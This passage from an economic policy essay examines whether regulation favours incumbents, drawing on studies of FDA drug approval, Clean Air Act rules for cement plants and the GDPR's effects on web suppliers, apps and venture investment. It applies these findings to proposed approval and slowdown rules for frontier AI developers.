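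*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how FDA regulation affected drug companies of different sizes, measured by their spending on research and development. It used productivity trends in Britain to separate the effect of American rules from changes that affected drug research everywhere. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had only moderate declines, and apparently gained overall because they faced less competition and sold more. Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs would predict this result.

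The result depends on how closely Britain resembles a United States without the FDA's rules. Britain also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of the American rules. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, had earlier listed five competing explanations for the decline in new American drugs. A British comparison can rule out causes common to both countries, such as scientists using up the easier discoveries, but not causes specific to the United States. Research productivity also does not count the patients whom stricter tests saved from useless or dangerous drugs.

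Later evidence suggests that delay by itself can discourage research. Using review times for drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005, Chorniy and Bailey found that a category of medicine with reviews three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. But the FDA may take longer to review drugs for diseases that are hard to treat, and those diseases would also attract fewer candidates. The figure combines small and large companies, so it supports Thomas on the harm from delay but not on which companies are harmed.

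Small biotechnology firms still discover many new medicines, but they often license them to a large company or sell themselves to one that can pay for the final trials and apply for approval. An approval rule for AI could have a similar effect, with start-ups still inventing things but Google or Microsoft bringing them to market.

### Cement plants after 1990

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every large American polluter to get an operating permit and required new plants to undergo extra environmental tests. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how these rules affected makers of Portland cement, the ingredient that binds concrete. According to industry estimates, the extra tests added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant. Existing plants had to pay for permits but not for the tests.

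Ryan used data from 1980 to 1999 on how cement companies entered, left and expanded in regional markets. He estimated the costs that would explain their decisions before and after the amendments, then simulated the industry with each set. The cost of entry had risen markedly, while the other costs had not changed significantly. Companies and their customers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, in an industry with yearly revenue below $10 billion. Established companies gained because fewer rivals entered. An analyst who counted only compliance spending would have concluded that the amendments hurt established companies, and would have understated the total loss by at least $300 million.

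These figures leave out any benefit from cleaner air, so they don't show that the amendments did more harm than good. The benefit may have been small at first, because the Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final emission limits under the amendments. As of 2009, Ryan knew of no plant that had changed its production process because of them. His model also compares two periods, so if something else made new plants more expensive after 1990, his estimates of the law's effect could include that increase.

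Cement is also unusually easy to protect from competition. Moving a ton 100 to 200 miles costs about a fifth of its price, so a company with no rival nearby faces little competition. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan later studied carbon rules for the same industry in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2012). Some of the designs they studied return part of the cost to companies as a production subsidy. A government could similarly pay for the safety tests of a challenger's first frontier model, so that the challenger wouldn't have to fund them before it had any sales.

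### How far the precedents apply to AI

Approval rules for frontier AI would differ from the drug and cement rules mainly in which companies they cover. Small drug makers had to meet the FDA's standard for every new drug, and only new cement plants faced the extra tests. Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly every start-up and apply to the leading companies. If a 60-day review delayed only the leaders' models, a company four months behind them would then be two months behind, or somewhat more if its own progress depends on their models.

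The precedents fit better for a challenger large enough to need approval, such as a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has no sales. Delay would hurt it more than fees would, because an AI model ages much faster than a drug. A sixty-day delay is about 2% of the life of a drug that sells for ten years, but a quarter of the life of a model that stays competitive for eight months. The delay would be the same for all new models, but it would also let models already on sale, most of which belong to incumbents, stay competitive for longer.

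A rule that required testing only for new models would share the feature of the cement rules that helped established companies. The American AI Security Act has this problem, because it requires a review before a model's first release or after a substantial modification. A model already on the market could stay there without review, while a newcomer's equally capable model waited up to 60 days. But the advantage wouldn't last long, because the wait is short and leading laboratories modify and replace their models often.

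Drug trials also take much longer than anything in these bills. Amodei writes in his essay that a drug candidate typically needs seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, which he wants to speed up. His own model for AI, aviation, also raises concerns about competition, since Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. But the cost of designing an airliner would keep most companies out even without certification, much as the cost of training does in AI.

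A regulator has good reason to test open-weight models longer than closed ones and refuse them more often, because nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas it can approve a closed model quickly and restrict it later. Legislators could therefore let closed models go on sale provisionally and require advance approval only for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities. That would be a sensible way to limit the danger, but it would delay the developers who do most to keep the leading firms' prices down.

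An American approval rule couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model weights abroad, and Americans could then download them. Congress would also have to restrict the use of those models. Gottheimer has proposed a limited version of this, the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. If Congress extended the ban to private companies, the leading American laboratories would lose their cheapest competitors, even if no American start-up needed a licence.

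## What the GDPR did to competition

Critics of AI regulation in Europe can point to a European precedent, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's law on personal data took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after it passed. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Mistral's Arthur Mensch told the French National Assembly in May 2026 that the combination of the GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act favours American giants, which can easily absorb the costs.

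The GDPR suits his argument well because it applied to firms of every size in markets that American companies led. It also took effect on a known date, so economists could count suppliers, apps and investments before and after. The law requires companies to limit the personal data they use, have a legal basis for using it, such as consent, and let people see, correct and delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

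### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors, host videos or connect to social media. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked these suppliers on 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned each site up to 14 times between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that made the browser appear to be in France. The average site had 14.5 suppliers just before the GDPR's compliance deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%.

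Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped only one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. The economists measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which gives an index from nearly 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly.

| Type of supplier | Index before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
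|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17% rise in concentration was small in absolute terms because it started from a very low level. But Google and Facebook account for all of it, since concentration among the other suppliers fell. Even these two lost customers. The share of sampled websites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0% in the first week.

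Most of the effect had disappeared by December, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the December figures, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and the study had no unaffected group of sites for comparison. The first-week figures are more reliable, since little else could have changed so many websites within a few days.

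Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but fined no company in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology to do their work. Websites that had dropped suppliers as a precaution could see that others had kept theirs without being punished.

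Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after, so they could compare the change with the earlier trend. They found that every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less, and its market share in advertising and analytics rose significantly. Less popular websites cut their suppliers more than popular ones did. Many sites that the law didn't cover, because both they and their visitors were outside the EU, also cut suppliers.

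These two studies are good evidence that the GDPR initially helped Google against its smaller rivals. Neither covers the market after 2018, so they can't establish that Google became permanently harder to replace. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly at a disadvantage, but it relies on the same two studies for that conclusion.

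Evidence from mobile apps is less clear. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no visible effect on the distribution of trackers, software that sends data about an app's users to other companies. Google and other large firms dominated this market, but small specialists such as AppLovin and Chartboost also reached fairly high shares. These specialists may have benefited from attracting less attention from regulators and the public, according to the paper. If so, uneven enforcement can favour small firms even when the law makes no exception for them.

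### The missing apps

The most alarming estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

The economists argue that the GDPR raised the cost of developing an app and reduced its expected revenue. Developers withdraw an existing app if its known revenue no longer covers the cost of compliance. Most of these apps have few users, so consumers lose little. But developers can't predict which new apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also prevents some successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The economists estimate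 that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the first part of this account. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was getting better at detecting copies and other low-quality products. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, the Play Store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no comparable drop. The researchers conclude that Google probably removed many of the apps whose exit Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR.

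That objection is convincing for the apps that disappeared, but less so for the fall in new ones. Janßen and colleagues report that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These shares are far smaller than the headline figures, though the survey missed developers who had already given up.

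A drop in the number of apps doesn't necessarily mean that large developers gained. The study measures how many apps customers could choose from, not the biggest developers' market share.

### Venture investment

Start-ups need money to challenge incumbents, so economists have also looked at investment. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture deals in the EU with those elsewhere up to about a year after the law took effect. A press release from the Data Catalyst Institute, which has supported Jia and Wagman's research, reports 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal.

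*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, first released June 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2019 and finds that, after the GDPR, American investors led 20.6% fewer deals in the EU, relative to deals in the United States, and invested 13.2% less money. European investors' deals fell by 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant. New companies and those that depend on data suffered most. NBER's summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback eased over time.

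Anything else that made Europe less attractive in 2018 could have produced the same pattern. A later version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), addresses this by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use less. Funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in the data-intensive European industries, relative to the others. This is stronger evidence that the GDPR was responsible, but it doesn't mean Europe lost 19.2% of its American funding. In the June version, joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely, so some Americans kept investing but let a European partner take the lead.

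People who cite this research often leave out its limits. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (December 2025), from the think tank ITIF, reports that venture investment in European technology firms has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR. That figure appears to be the short-run fall in the number of deals, presented as a lasting fall in investment. ITIF sets it beside a $1.21 trillion transatlantic gap in venture funding between 2015 and 2024. If American investors had withheld $1.6 billion every year from May 2018 to the end of 2024, the total would be about $11 billion, or less than 1% of that gap. This supports the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) endorses, that blaming the GDPR for Europe's lag in innovation is too simple.

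### Why large firms had an advantage

Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, describe three ways a privacy law could favour large firms. Large firms have more resources for compliance, business customers may prefer them as suppliers, and people may consent more readily to companies they recognise.

The app study supports the compliance-cost explanation, since 85% of the developers surveyed complained of administrative burdens. So does a study by Frey and Presidente, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). They found that across many countries the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. But not all the costs were fixed, since some grew with the amount of data a firm used. The same paper cites an estimate by Demirer and colleagues that the law made data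 22% more expensive for European firms to use.

Customers' choices probably mattered more in the market for website suppliers. Peukert and colleagues explain that under the GDPR a website can share legal responsibility for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so it has reason to choose suppliers it trusts to comply. A website may also keep the supplier that earns it the most money. In 2018 Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent, which made them less convenient to use, but websites kept them anyway. This suggests that ease of compliance was not the main attraction.

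Consent explains little of the rise in concentration. The index rose by 25 points both among websites that used a known consent tool and among those that didn't. Websites that asked for consent also rarely showed visitors a list of suppliers, so few visitors could have favored a name they recognized. Large firms may still have gained by asking their own users for consent directly, which a study of website suppliers wouldn't detect. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, concludes that companies that deal directly with consumers have an advantage over advertising firms that don't.

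### Who wanted the law

The GDPR grew out of a 1995 European data protection directive that predates Google and Facebook. Large American technology companies later lobbied to weaken the GDPR draft, and none of these studies offers evidence that they asked for the duties that helped them. The law is therefore close to a natural test of whether rules can entrench large firms without regulatory capture. It gave Google an advantage the company had not sought, although the measured gain in market share was modest and mostly short-lived.

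*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an "uncomfortable fit" between this evidence and Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The effects are consistent with that claim, but inferring capture from them would repeat Bartel and Thomas's mistake about workplace safety. The paper's stronger point is that firms' accounts record the costs of privacy rules but not the benefits. Peukert and colleagues found one sign of a benefit, a lasting fall in the use of cookies from outside suppliers, which can track people across websites.

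### A general rule and a high threshold

The GDPR has no size threshold comparable to the revenue thresholds in American frontier laws or the compute threshold for the AI Act's upper tier. Most of the harm economists found among small firms came from costs that such a threshold would spare them, though it wouldn't stop customers from choosing larger firms instead.

Suppose one large supplier has half of a market and fifty small ones have 1% each. The table shows how different rules could change this hypothetical market's concentration index.

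| Invented rule and response | Large firm's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 2,550 |
| The rule covers everyone, ten small firms close, and their customers spread across the rest in proportion | 55.6% | 3,136 |
| The rule covers only the large firm, and a tenth of its customers leave for exempt suppliers | 45% | 2,086 |
| The rule covers only the large firm, and a tenth of the small firms' customers move to it | 55% | 3,066 |

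The third row could describe a safety rule that delays a leading laboratory's models while customers switch to cheaper ones. The last row could apply if banks and hospitals came to see an audited laboratory as the safe choice. In that case, exempt small developers would pay nothing to comply but would end up almost as badly off as under a rule that forced a fifth of them to close.

Whether slowdown rules would affect competition as the GDPR did depends largely on whether customers share the legal risk. The American frontier laws place their duties on developers, so a bank isn't punished for buying from an exempt start-up that has no safety framework. Websites had no such protection under the GDPR. If legislators made companies liable for choosing an unaudited model, they would recreate the pressure that sent websites to Google, and exempting developers below a revenue threshold would do little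 to relieve it.

### What else carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR limits how companies use data but not how fast they improve their products, so these studies don't measure how a slowdown rule that applied only to the leading firms would affect those firms' competitive position. The studies are a better guide to the effects of paperwork, audits and uncertainty about what a law requires, especially on the specialist developers that a low compute threshold might cover.

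Economists studying the GDPR also had data on thousands of websites and apps, so they could average out accidents at individual companies. A frontier AI rule would bind only a handful of laboratories. If one fell behind, researchers would struggle to tell whether the cause was the rule, a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

After the GDPR took effect, websites with only a few EU visitors dropped about twice as many suppliers as those whose visitors were mostly in the EU. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with little European business risked as much as one that earned everything there. The AI Act also ties its fines to worldwide revenue, so a foreign developer with few European customers may decide that they aren't worth the risk. Europeans would then have fewer suppliers, but Mistral would face less competition.

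Faster enforcement could make the AI Act's effects last longer than the GDPR's did. Privacy regulators took two and a half years to fine anyone in the market for website suppliers, and most of the early rise in concentration had faded long before then. The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining its powers. If it keeps up that pace, developers will have less reason to relax after the first few months, and the Act's first year could be a better guide to its lasting effect on competition than the GDPR's first week was.
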